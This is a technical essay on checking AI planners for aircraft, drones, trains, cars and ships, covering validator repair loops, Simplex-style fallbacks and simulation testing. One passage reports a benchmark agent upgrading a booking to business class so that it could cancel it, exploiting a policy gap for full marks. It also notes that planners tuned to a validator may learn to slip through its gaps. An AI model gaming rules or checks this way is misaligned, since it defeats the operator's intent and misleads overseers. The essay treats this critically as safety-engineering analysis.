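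A validator that only blocks bad plans can be nearly useless to the person who needs a plan. In the study where agents invented identifiers, the safeguards stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. This is one study of one kind of task, and the figure for transport could be very different. Still, an airline should measure how many flights get a lawful plan as well as how many bad plans the validator stops.

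### Loops that never converge

Retries help less than the first-attempt pass rate suggests. In one test, *Soteria*'s planner had to write each plan as a single piece. On the first attempt, 23.3% of plans passed, and 38 of 60 (63%) passed before the retries ran out. If every attempt had the same independent chance of passing, 88% would have passed within eight attempts. A plan that fails several times probably has a problem that the planner cannot solve, so another attempt is less likely to succeed than the first.

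The planner did much better when it could assemble its plan from procedures that the verifier had already checked. With these procedures, 48.5% of plans passed on the first attempt and 65 of 68 passed in the end. Most of the remaining failures were syntax errors, which a retry can fix. Without the checked procedures, the same rule violations persisted from round to round because fixing them meant redesigning the plan. An airline could also prepare checked parts of plans, such as common routes around a frequently closed zone, but it would have to recheck them whenever closures, weather or aircraft weights changed.

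Some loops cannot converge because no lawful plan exists, as with delaying Route B. The program running the loop should keep every rejected version and stop if the planner submits one again or if the margins have not improved for several rounds. It should then report which rules conflict so that a dispatcher can change something the planner is not allowed to change, such as the crew.

An airline should set the limit on rounds by recording how many rejected plans each extra round fixes and stopping where the number becomes negligible. Some tasks may not leave time for that many rounds. In *Soteria*'s airline tasks, planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model, but one turn in a hundred took longer than about 5 to 8 seconds. A dispatcher at the gate can wait that long, but a controller separating two aircraft may not be able to.

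Fast convergence doesn't prove that the plans are good, because any loop converges quickly if the judge is lenient. Dantas and colleagues cite a system in which one language model judged another's plans. Within three rounds, 96.5% of the plans converged, but the judge detected at most 90% of the errors.

When its retries run out, *Soteria* proceeds with the most fully verified plan it has and relies on the monitor to catch any remaining problems. This is reasonable for a hotel or retail booking, where blocking the last step does little harm, but it is a poor rule for a flight, where the monitor's warning may come too late. A plan that still breaks a hard constraint should stay rejected, and the system should use its fallback.

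### Building the limits into the planner

Instead of repairing an unlawful plan, a system can prevent the planner from producing one. Classical route-finders already do this. A*, the shortest-path method in the air-taxi experiment, searches only the permitted space, so it never enters a no-fly zone, and all its routes were valid.

Language models write text in small units called tokens and can in principle choose any token next, so they need an extra component to enforce rules. Constrained generation removes the choices that would break a rule before the model picks one. Agent-C does this with a solver that tests logical formulas. According to Dantas and colleagues, it raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. The higher completion score is plausible because the model went on to a permitted action instead of stopping at a refusal.

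This works best for rules that a program can test on half a plan. A closed zone is suitable, since each leg either crosses it or doesn't. Duty limits are harder because they depend on when the aircraft parks, and the generator could write several acceptable legs before finding that every possible ending is too late. It can avoid some dead ends by discarding a partial route as soon as

$$t_{\text{used}} + t_{\text{shortest remaining}} > L$$

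where $L$ is the duty limit. The estimate of the shortest remaining time must never be too high, or the generator will discard lawful routes.

A planner with built-in limits wastes fewer rounds, and I would choose it over repair where the rules suit it. Its plans still need the outside check, because the built-in limits may contain the same misreading of the law or the same outdated closures as the rest of the planner. A* scored perfectly on three geometric rules, but the test had no rules on fuel or weather. A closure can also appear after the planner finishes and before the aircraft leaves.

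When a planner already enforces the same rules as the outside check, each rejection also shows that the two programs disagree about a rule, a calculation or the data. Staff expect frequent rejections in a repair loop, but this kind of planner should almost never produce one. Engineers should investigate every case, even if the planner fixes the plan on the next attempt.

### Planners tuned to the validator

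Engineers may use the validator's verdicts to improve the planner, for example by training it to produce plans that pass. The acceptance rate will probably rise, but this could be because more plans are lawful or because more plans exploit gaps in the rules. Engineers cannot tell which from the acceptance rate alone.

*Soteria* describes a case of the second possibility, although the case involved no training and no safeguards. A customer wanted to cancel a booking that did not qualify for cancellation. The airline's policy allowed customers to cancel business-class bookings, so the agent upgraded the booking to business class and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave full marks because the booking ended up cancelled. The researchers' formula for this rule accepts any booking that an earlier lookup showed to be in business class. On its own, the formula would therefore allow the same workaround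 if the agent looked up the booking again after the upgrade.

Simply trying many plans has a similar effect to training. Let $g$ be the chance that a proposed plan is lawful, and $u$ the chance that it breaks a rule in a way the validator misses. If each round is a fresh attempt, the chance that the loop accepts a bad plan within $n$ rounds is

$$\frac{u}{g+u}\,\big[\,1-(1-g-u)^n\,\big]$$

In each round, $g$ is the chance of accepting a good plan and $u$ is the chance of accepting a bad one. On an easy request, with $g$ at 80% and $u$ at 0.1%, about 1 accepted plan in 800 is bad. On a hard request, $g$ might be only 1%, and if $u$ stays the same, 1 accepted plan in 11 is bad. The chance of accepting a bad plan on the hard request is 0.1% with one round, 0.8% with eight and 6% with a hundred. Real rounds are not independent, but an accepted plan still deserves less trust when the request is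 harder and the loop is longer.

This is a reason to limit the rounds even when computing power is plentiful. The validator's record should also show how many plans were rejected before one was accepted, and a dispatcher should look more closely at a plan that passed only on the eighth attempt. Limiting the detail in the validator's messages is a less attractive remedy. Exact margins help a planner produce plans that barely satisfy a rule, but without them it may be unable to repair a rejected plan. It is better to give full details during the loop and keep verdicts from live operation out of the training data until engineers have reviewed them.

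Held-out checks test accepted plans in a way the planner has had no chance to adapt to. An airline can have a second team code the rules, or ask dispatchers to examine a random sample of accepted plans, and send the results only to the engineers. If a held-out check finds a breach before departure, the airline must still stop the flight, but it should send the plan to a dispatcher rather than back to the planner. If a sample of 300 plans contains no breaches, the airline can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below about 1%. If the loop accepts more plans each month while the held-out checks find more faults, the planner is adapting to the validator. Once engineers train the planner on the held-out results, they need new held-out checks.

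Plans close to a limit should be reviewed separately. Bunching near a limit raises the risk of a breach, though it doesn't prove a fault, since any planner that minimises cost will use what the law allows. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans with duty margins spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes, about 100 crews parked late. If tuning reduced all the margins to between 0 and 2 minutes, about 420 would park late, and a validator that tested only the forecast would accept every plan.

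The air-taxi experiment may be an example of this. When the operator asked for the greatest distance from no-fly zones, o3-mini's average clearance was 5.88 km when it worked alone but 4.52 km with the memory and coach, even though more of its routes were valid. Tabrizian and colleagues suggest that the revisions favoured validity over distance. The averages cover only valid routes, so the drop could also have occurred because the newly valid routes came from tighter airspace. With o4-mini, average clearance rose from 5.58 to 6.07 km. An airline can distinguish between the two explanations by comparing margins on the same requests before and after each change to the planner.

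## What to do when no plan passes: aircraft, drones, trains, ships and cars

When a repair loop ends without a lawful plan, what happens next depends on where the vehicle is. An aircraft at the gate can stay there, but one over an ocean keeps flying the last plan the validator accepted, even if a storm or closure has since made that plan unsafe. Rejecting proposals is therefore safe only if the vehicle has a fallback, which is a safe action it can take without a new plan. Engineers choose and test the fallback in advance.

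### A complex function with a simple backup

Control engineers have worked on fallbacks since the 1990s under the name Simplex. A Simplex system has four parts:

1. A complex function, such as a learned controller, proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether a backup could still keep the vehicle safe after that action.
3. A switch lets the action through if the backup could, and otherwise puts the backup in control.
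4. The backup does something simple, such as braking or levelling the wings.

ASTM F3269, an aviation standard from ASTM International, uses the same arrangement under the name run-time assurance. The arrangement is attractive because engineers need to prove only the monitor, switch and backup correct. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that this proof gets no harder as the complex function grows, and that engineers need not repeat it after each update. The paper also warns that engineers still need some confidence in the complex function.

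The complex function can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, told the student three times to recover. At the third call, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

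*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the original Simplex design protects against faults in the complex controller only if the backup and the switching logic run correctly. The backup also needs to be as independent of the complex controller as a validator is of its planner, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours different algorithms or sensors for the backup and the complex controller.

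### Switching while the backup can still succeed

A vehicle can be within all its limits now and still be certain to break one later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph two feet from a wall, which no brakes can stop in time. The monitor must therefore test whether the vehicle is within its limits now and whether the backup would still work. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on.

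For a car heading straight at a wall, let $d$ be the distance, $v$ the speed and $a$ the braking rate. The car can stop in time if $d \ge v^2/2a$. At 100 mph, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 125 metres. The monitor also needs a margin, because the car keeps moving between checks. If the monitor runs every $\Delta$ seconds and the speed stays constant, it should let the car continue only if

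$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,\Delta$$

Checking once a second adds 45 metres, so the brakes must come on no later than 170 metres from the wall. If the monitor were set to brake at 125 metres, the car could be 126 metres from the wall at one check and 81 metres from it at the next.

Few vehicles have such a simple formula. Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues note that this becomes very difficult for complex vehicles and tends to exclude many safe states. The alternative is to simulate the backup during operation and check that it reaches a state the vehicle can hold, such as parked for a car or circling for a fixed-wing aircraft. The simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

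*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses checks during operation instead of proving in advance that the backup is safe. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), systems of this type can use a stored safe plan if the check runs out of time. An airline could similarly keep a diversion that the validator has already checked, for use if the planner fails to produce a lawful route.

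The system also needs a rule for ending the fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the vehicle to settle under the backup controller for a minimum time before switching back, because rapid switching can make a vehicle unstable even if both controllers are stable. A flight has a similar problem on a longer timescale. If the planner turned the aircraft back towards its destination after every slight improvement in the forecast, the turns could use up the fuel needed for the diversion.

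### Aircraft: keeping an airport within reach

Before departure, the fallback is to wait. This costs money and may use up the crew's duty time, but the airline can then change the crew or cancel the flight.

In the air, circling is only a temporary fallback because it burns fuel. The lasting fallback is a landing, so a validator should check that the new route keeps a suitable airport within reach. Let $F$ be the fuel on board now, $R$ the amount to keep for landing and $b$ the fuel burned per minute. If $T_a(t)$ is the flying time to airport $a$ from the aircraft's position $t$ minutes from now, the flight can still divert there at time $t$ if

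$$t + T_a(t) \le \frac{F - R}{b}$$

Suppose a jet has 5,200 kg of fuel, burns 40 kg a minute and must keep 1,200 kg in reserve, so it can fly for another 100 minutes. A proposed reroute reaches the destination in 90 minutes and passes the ordinary fuel check. The only other suitable airport is 30 minutes away now, and each minute on the new route adds half a minute to that. After $t$ minutes on the route, the flight can still divert there only if $30 + 1.5t \le 100$, so the option lasts for the next 46 minutes. After that it has to land at its destination, which is still more than 40 minutes away. If the crew and controllers need ten minutes to arrange a diversion, they must start by minute 36.

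In still air and at a steady fuel burn, flying on never brings a new airport within range, because the aircraft could have flown straight there from the start. The validator can therefore calculate the last time the aircraft can divert to each airport. After the latest of these times, the flight is committed to its destination. The airline could reject any plan that leaves the flight committed for a long time, or accept it on condition that the dispatcher confirms the destination's weather and runway before minute 36.

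The validator should count an airport as an option only if it will be open when the aircraft would arrive, with acceptable weather and a long enough runway. It should also repeat the calculation for a loss of cabin pressure, which forces the aircraft to descend to an altitude where it burns more fuel. A nearby alternate may close for the same reason as the destination. For example, the 2025 outage that stopped flights at both main Dallas airports could have affected a flight using one as the alternate for the other.

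*Dynamic Path Planning Automation Architecture for Advanced Air Mobility* (Sharma, 2025) describes a NASA design for automating path planning on air taxis and other new aircraft. Separate parts of the system create flight paths, evaluate them and manage contingencies. The aim is to have a safe and acceptable path available throughout the flight.

A controller's tool needs a fallback that works even if the next instruction never arrives. Kent and colleagues test for this by simulating lost radio contact. If an instruction keeps aircraft apart for several minutes without further instructions, the controller has time to take over when the planner stops.

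### Drones: stopping, landing and falling

Many drones can hover, but only while the battery lasts. They can also land, fly home or, as a last resort, cut their motors. Each of these needs its own check, because a direct flight home may cross a restricted zone and an immediate landing may put the drone on a road.

NASA's Safeguard, which Dill, Young and Hayhurst described in 2016, is a geofencing device that works separately from the autopilot. It compares the drone's position with the boundaries of the area the drone must stay in and any zones it must avoid, and can end the flight before the drone crosses one. To do this safely, it has to allow for the distance the drone would travel while falling.

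A drone can travel farther forward after its motors are cut than it would while braking. A drone flying at 15 metres per second that can brake at 3 metres per second squared needs about 38 metres to stop. If its motors stop at a height of 60 metres, it falls for 3.5 seconds and travels about 52 metres forward, ignoring air resistance. A geofence that cuts the motors would therefore have to act sooner than one that brakes the drone, and both need extra margin for position errors and delays.

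*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) combines a language-model planner with a separate geometric check. The model turns a request into a complete list of commands, and the check tests each movement command before it reaches the autopilot. If a command would take the drone outside the geofence, the system aborts it and asks the model for a new plan, up to a set number of times. If an altitude is too high or too low, the system changes it to the nearest permitted value.

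Changing the altitude can create a new danger. Suppose the model plans to climb to 60 metres to clear a 50-metre mast, but the legal ceiling is 45 metres. Lowering the altitude to 45 metres makes it lawful but puts the drone on course to hit the mast. Like a repaired plan, the altered version needs to go through every check again, including the obstacle check.

Uysal and colleagues tried 108 requests in simulation, eight of which were meant to break safety limits. They studied how the system behaved and did not measure success rates. Safety aborts could end the mission by design. But *PEACE* does not specify what the drone should do after a mission fails in the air, so anyone flying it would still have to choose a fallback.

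Operators can prevent many conflicts before take-off through strategic deconfliction. Each operator shares which blocks of airspace its drone will occupy and when. If two plans overlap in space and time, one operator changes its plan or waits. In July 2024 the FAA authorised Wing and Zipline to use this method to make deliveries in the same airspace near Dallas. The method works well before take-off, when a drone can wait, but a drone that has to leave its planned airspace in flight still needs a way to avoid the others.

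### Trains: refusing a route and applying the brakes

Railways have the clearest separation between planning and safety. A traffic planner, whether a person or an AI system, decides which train should go first and then requests a route from the interlocking, which controls the signals and points. The interlocking rejects the request if the route conflicts with one already set or if a train is in the way. A bad plan may cause long delays, but the planner cannot make the interlocking accept a conflicting route.

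In the European Train Control System, a form of automatic train protection, trackside equipment sends each train a limit on how far it may go. The onboard computer calculates how fast the train can travel and still stop within that distance, and applies the brakes if the train exceeds that speed. A train at 200 km/h that slows by 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 2.2 km and 80 seconds to stop, so the computer has to act long before the danger is in sight.

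Engineers also design railway equipment so that a fault has the same effect as a rejection. For example, if a train-detection circuit loses power, the signals treat that stretch of track as occupied. A validator that returns "cannot decide" when its data feed fails follows the same principle.

These protections can still fail together. In July 2011, near Wenzhou in China, lightning damaged trackside equipment, which then showed an occupied stretch of track as clear. Train protection had stopped one train there for several minutes. The signals let a second train into the same stretch, and the collision killed 40 people. Stopping was a safe fallback for the first train only if the system controlling the second had detected it.

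The railway arrangement is a strong model for checking AI planners, but it depends on trains being able to stop and wait. It also checks only a narrow set of rules. Two trains on a single track can face each other, each waiting for the other to move, without breaking a safety rule. The traffic planner has to prevent this, and staff have to resolve it if the planner doesn't.

### Cars: checking a learned trajectory in a fraction of a second

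In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye turned some of the rules of careful driving into formulas. They called the result responsibility-sensitive safety. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

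or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it responds, then brakes at no less than $b_r$, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$.

If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and $a$, $b_r$ and $b_f$ are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 79 metres. If the front car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, the distance falls to 60 metres. Someone has to choose these values, and cautious values make the car leave long gaps that others can cut into.

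When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake until the gap is safe again. The method is meant to keep the automated car from causing a collision, but it cannot prevent one if another driver swerves into the car too suddenly for it to respond.

Developers of learned driving systems describe separate checks but publish few details. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies trajectories from a generative model. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that the company published this account after a few deadly incidents involving pets. Waymo claims that, over more than 100 million miles, its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have. That figure covers the whole system, so it does not measure how many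 bad trajectories the validation layer stopped.

Waymo's validation layer may not be fully independent of the planner it checks. According to Waymo, the same underlying model generates trajectories and produces signals for validating them. If the validation layer relied only on that model to detect pedestrians, it could miss the same person the planner missed. Waymo may have other checks that it has not described.

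NVIDIA (2025) shows a similar arrangement in a diagram of its Halos safety system. A learned model proposes a plan, and safety guardrails send either the validated plan or a fallback plan to the car's controls. A conventional system, with separate stages for perception, prediction and planning, runs alongside the learned model. NVIDIA also describes rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars already have. The company is describing a product it sells, and it gives no error rates for the guardrails.

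Stopping is the usual fallback for a car, but where and when it stops matter. In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, but the robotaxi had misjudged what had happened. A system with several fallbacks needs reliable information to choose between them.

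### Ships: collision rules that call for judgement

Ships usually have more time than cars, but they cannot stop quickly. The manoeuvring standards of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, generally allow a ship to travel up to 15 times its own length in an emergency stop, which is 4.5 km for a 300-metre ship. A stopped ship can also drift onto rocks or block a busy channel.

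The international collision regulations are harder to code than a fuel minimum. When two power-driven ships are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must keep out of the way, and a program can usually determine which ship that is. But that ship must also act "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", and the regulations give no number for either. Another rule allows ships to depart from the regulations to avoid immediate danger.

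A validator can calculate how close two ships will pass if neither changes course, and require a minimum distance, such as one nautical mile. The shipping company would have to choose that distance. A manoeuvre that meets it could still be unlawful, for example if the ship turns in a direction it is supposed to avoid under the regulations. For questions of seamanship, the validator should return "cannot decide" early enough for an officer to act.

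In May 2026 IMO adopted its first international code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, which applies to cargo ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

The text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026) covers fallbacks in more detail than collision avoidance. A ship that leaves the conditions it was designed for should enter a predefined fallback state, which its operators must be able to test. If the risk assessment requires it, the ship should have more than one independent fallback available at all times during normal operation. If the ship goes beyond its fallback states, the crew or remote operators should activate a contingency plan. The ship should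 also raise an alert if it needs a fallback state but cannot enter one.

The Code leaves the choice of fallback to the ship's designers, subject to approval. This is reasonable because anchoring may be safe near a coast but impossible in deep water. Under the Code, the navigation system should also not use or change a voyage plan until the ship's master, on board or ashore, has verified and approved it. The means of overriding the system should be independent of it and work immediately.

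Under the Code, a navigation system avoiding a collision should act in time, follow the collision regulations and not create another intolerable risk. The Code sets no numerical test for any of these, so each designer has to propose one and persuade the approving authority to accept it.

### The fallbacks compared

The times in this table are rough guides for typical conditions.

| Vehicle | Constraint | Checker | Fallback | Time available | Evidence of use |
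|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft at the gate | Fuel, crew hours, closed airspace | Flight-planning and crew software; EUROCONTROL for routes in Europe | Wait, change the plan or cancel | Minutes to hours | Daily use for ordinary flight plans |
| Aircraft in flight | A suitable airport within fuel range | Crew and dispatcher, with planning software | Divert | Until the last diversion time | Routine for people; Sharma's automated system is a design |
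| Drone | Geofence, altitude, other drones | Separate geofencing device; shared flight plans | Hover, land, return or cut the motors | Seconds in the air; longer before take-off | Deliveries with shared plans near Dallas; *PEACE* in simulation only |
| Train | Clear track and speed limits | Interlocking and automatic train protection | Brake and wait | About a minute at high speed | Decades of daily service |
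| Car | Safe distance from other road users | Distance formulas; developers' own validation layers | Brake, stop or pull over | A few seconds or less | Waymo's cars carry passengers; no published figures for its validation layer alone |
| Ship | Collision rules and safe water | Officers; autonomous navigation systems | Slow down, hold position, anchor or hand over to a person | Usually minutes | Trials and a small number of crewless or remotely operated ships |

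## Testing planner and validator in simulation

Simulation lets an airline try a planner, a validator and a fallback on thousands of flights, including emergencies that nobody would stage with a real aircraft. Engineers should test the validator alone, then the planner alone, and then both together. If they start by running both together and no bad plan gets through, they can't tell whether the validator works or the planner produced no bad plans.

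### The validator alone

These tests need plans whose correct verdict is already known. Boundary cases are the easiest to write. In the earlier example, Route A with 200 kg of extra fuel passed the fuel check by 80 kg. The plan should still pass if testers remove exactly 80 kg, but it should fail only the fuel check if they remove 81 kg.

The plan with 81 kg less fuel contains a seeded violation, a breach that testers put into a lawful plan. A program can make thousands of these from past flight plans, varying the rule, the size of the breach and the point in the flight. If the validator catches all 3,000 seeded violations of one kind, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of that kind. Without seeding, a planner that breaks a rule in 1 plan in 100 would have to write 300,000 plans to supply that many violations.

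The planner's own mistakes may be harder to catch than seeded ones, as in the earlier example of hard and easy plans. Testers should therefore add the planner's mistakes to the test set as they find them.

Nobody has worked out the correct verdict for many real flight plans, but testers can still use these plans by making a change whose effect on the verdict they know. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. For example, adding fuel should never turn a pass on minimum fuel into a fail. Moving both a flight and a closure one hour later should not change whether the route enters the closed zone.

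Testers also need to deliberately corrupt the data. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes typical faults in air traffic records. If two flights have the same callsign by mistake, they can look like one aircraft moving at an impossible speed, and a filter may then delete valid positions. The system may also record "descend when ready" as "descend now", so a simulated aircraft descends too early. For a flight-plan validator, testers could also duplicate a message, swap kilograms for pounds or freeze a feed so that it keeps sending old values. The correct response is usually "cannot decide". If the validator accepts a plan using data it should have recognised as invalid, testers should record a fault even if the plan happens to be lawful.

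To test the effect of late data separately, testers can delay the list of closures by one minute, then five, then an hour, and count the plans that the validator accepts but would have rejected with the current list. The results help the airline decide how old the list may be before the validator has to return "cannot decide". A controller's tool needs a much shorter limit. Keane and colleagues want messages between an AI agent and their simulation to arrive within one radar update, or about six seconds.

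Comparing the validator with a second implementation of the rules, as recommended earlier, can reveal violations that the seeded tests left out. Testers can also estimate how many violations both programs missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. If the programs find $n_1$ and $n_2$ violations, and $n_{12}$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}}$$

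Suppose one program finds 90 violations, the other finds 80, and 72 are on both lists. The estimated total is 100. The programs found 98 between them, so both probably missed about two. The formula assumes that the programs miss violations independently. If both programmers made the same mistake, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the estimate is too low.

### Two error rates, reported separately

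The missed-violation rate is the share of violating plans that the validator accepts. The false-rejection rate is the share of lawful plans that it rejects. The table compares three hypothetical validators on the same 10,000 plans, 100 of which break a hard constraint.

| Validator | Violating plans accepted | Lawful plans rejected | Missed-violation rate | False-rejection rate | Correct verdicts overall |
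|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 100% | 0% | 99.0% |
| A | 50 of 100 | 10 of 9,900 | 50% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| B | 1 of 100 | 59 of 9,900 | 1% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

Validators A and B have the same overall score, but A lets through half of the violations. About 1 in 200 of the plans that A accepts contains a violation, compared with 1 in 10,000 for B. Even a validator that accepts every plan gets 99% of its verdicts right.

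The overall score also depends on the mix of plans. If testers used equal numbers of lawful and violating plans, A would score 75% and B 99.2%. The two error rates would stay the same, as long as the plans were of the same kinds as before.

Testers should also report the share of "cannot decide" verdicts separately for lawful and violating plans. Otherwise, a validator could achieve low error rates by referring every difficult plan to a dispatcher.

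### The planner alone, then both together

When testing the planner alone, engineers should judge its plans with the second implementation and human experts instead of the validator, because any violation the validator missed would not count against the planner. The tests should use requests that the planner's developers have not seen, and record how often the planner produces a lawful plan, how long it takes and how good the plan is.

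The combined test covers the repair loop and the fallback. Engineers count how many flights get a lawful plan, how many rounds this takes, and how often the system needs its fallback. The simulated aircraft has to keep moving while the planner and validator run. At 480 knots, it flies four nautical miles during a 30-second loop and may already have passed the turn in the new route.

Engineers should also test common-cause failures at this stage by corrupting the data before it reaches either program, so that both receive the same wrong closure or fuel weight. Corrupting only the validator's copy shows how it handles a disagreement, but not what happens when both programs are wrong in the same way.

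### Recorded traffic and generated scenarios

Replaying recorded traffic gives realistic routes, weather and timing, but violations are rare because controllers and dispatchers had already removed most of the dangers. The recorded aircraft also cannot react to the planner's changes. If the planner turns one flight left, a real controller might move a second flight out of the way, but in the replay the second flight stays on its recorded path.

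Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, partly solves this with a digital twin, a simulation that can use recorded or live data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user chooses one or more sectors to simulate. Aircraft inside those sectors respond to instructions, while the twin replays the traffic outside them. A flight that leaves a simulated sector remains simulated, but the replayed aircraft around it cannot react to it.

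Generated scenarios can include situations that are rare in the records. The Bluebird team can vary the amount of traffic, the weather and the angles at which aircraft meet, and can repeat any scenario exactly. They also use language models to turn written requests into scenarios. In benchmark tests with 2 to 30 aircraft, GPT-5 met every stated requirement after receiving feedback on its errors. However, a scenario can match the request and still be unlike real traffic, so Keane and colleagues also plan to compare the scenarios with recorded traffic they have set aside. A generator will also leave out any danger that its settings cannot express.

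### Searching for failures

With replay and random generation, engineers have to wait for something to go wrong. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a program that searches for failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a nearby aircraft. The FAA was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. The search works as follows:

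1. The program chooses the random disturbances for the next moment, such as a sensor error or a slow pilot.
2. The simulator moves the aircraft forward.
3. These steps repeat until the aircraft have a near mid-air collision or the run ends.
4. The program scores the run and uses the score to choose disturbances for the next one.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) counts a near mid-air collision when two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The search looks for the most likely sequence of states $s_t$ that ends in one:

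$$\max \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to a near mid-air collision}$$

The ACAS X simulator was too complicated for the program to control every part directly, so the program chose the starting numbers, or seeds, for the simulator's random-number generators.

A simpler example shows why likelihood matters. Suppose a crew will break its duty limit if the flight runs 10 minutes late. Delays from taxiing and from wind are independent and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 4 and 3 minutes. The most likely way to be exactly 10 minutes late is to lose 6.4 minutes to taxiing and 3.6 to wind. This combination, which testers would miss if they varied one delay at a time, is about three times as likely as losing all 10 minutes to taxiing.

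The ACAS X team searched encounters involving two or three aircraft and passed the results to the developers. The team also used a differential version of the method to compare ACAS X with TCAS. An airline could adapt this version to search for plans that an old version of its validator rejects and a new one accepts. Such a search might have revealed that the UK flight-plan software lost a check when its supplier rewrote the software in 2021.

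The search can use only the disturbances that the simulator models. If it finds no failure, it may not have run for long enough. The search also does not measure how often failures occur, because thousands of individually unlikely sequences can add up to a considerable risk.

### How Bluebird's twin models uncertainty

The twin covers the upper airspace of the London Area Control Centre, from 19,500 feet up. This airspace has 32 basic sectors, which staff combine into 5 to 15 larger ones depending on traffic. The twin's records cover more than 20 million flights since 2016 and include flight plans, controllers' instructions, weather and radar positions about every six seconds. It can simulate the whole area about ten times faster than real time, and a single sector about fifty times faster.

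Two aircraft of the same type can respond differently to the same instruction. Controllers usually don't know an aircraft's weight, how quickly its pilots will respond or which settings the airline uses. The twin starts with BADA, EUROCONTROL's standard model of aircraft performance, and adds variation learned from recorded flights. For a descending aircraft at height $h$, the drag is

$$D(h) = \mu_D(h) + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i(h)$$

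Here $\mu_D$ is the average drag at that height, and each $\phi_i$ is a typical pattern of deviation from that average. The twin draws the weights $\alpha_i$ at random for each aircraft. A similar formula gives the airspeed, and for climbs the twin varies thrust instead of drag. BADA's energy equations keep the resulting paths physically plausible.

The AI agents receive a wind forecast, but the simulated aircraft fly through a "true" wind that the agents cannot see. A simple simulated pilot carries out instructions after a delay and can misinterpret them.

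### How accurate the twin is

Pepper and colleagues compared how long Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft in this airspace, took to complete their descents in simulation and in recorded flights kept out of the training data. The two sets of times differed by 31.8 seconds on a standard measure, the Wasserstein distance. The share of aircraft that had finished descending by any given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points. Keane and colleagues have not set a failure threshold for this test, so the results describe the twin's accuracy but do not show that it is good enough.

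The twin can also predict a single most likely path. For one week of 737-800 descents, its average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. If it lasted two minutes, even the smaller error would put an aircraft off its predicted height by more than the 1,000 feet of vertical separation that controllers must keep. The result may also overstate the twin's accuracy, because the test week began on 1 July 2019 and Keane and colleagues trained the model on data from July to September 2019. All of the data come from one summer.

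The twin also reproduces the simulator that NATS uses to train controllers. Researchers replayed trainees' instructions from that simulator in the twin and measured how far each aircraft strayed from its original path. Instructors suggested tolerances of 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally, half the required separation. In the three exercises later used as exams, between 92.1% and 100% of aircraft stayed within these limits. Researchers checked the rest by hand to make sure that their deviations had not created or removed a conflict.

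The twin does not yet simulate every part of air traffic control. It cannot simulate holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly at a certain speed "or greater" as an order to fly at exactly that speed. Keane and colleagues have described the evidence needed to show that the twin is accurate enough for its purpose, but they do not yet claim to have shown this.

The FAA has published much less about the simulations behind SMART, its scheduling tool. CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026) reports the agency's head saying that three companies' digital twins showed how the airspace works "at about a 96% confidence level". He did not explain what the 96% measured. A twin could predict 96% of arrival times well but descent rates poorly.

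### An exam for controllers, adapted for machines

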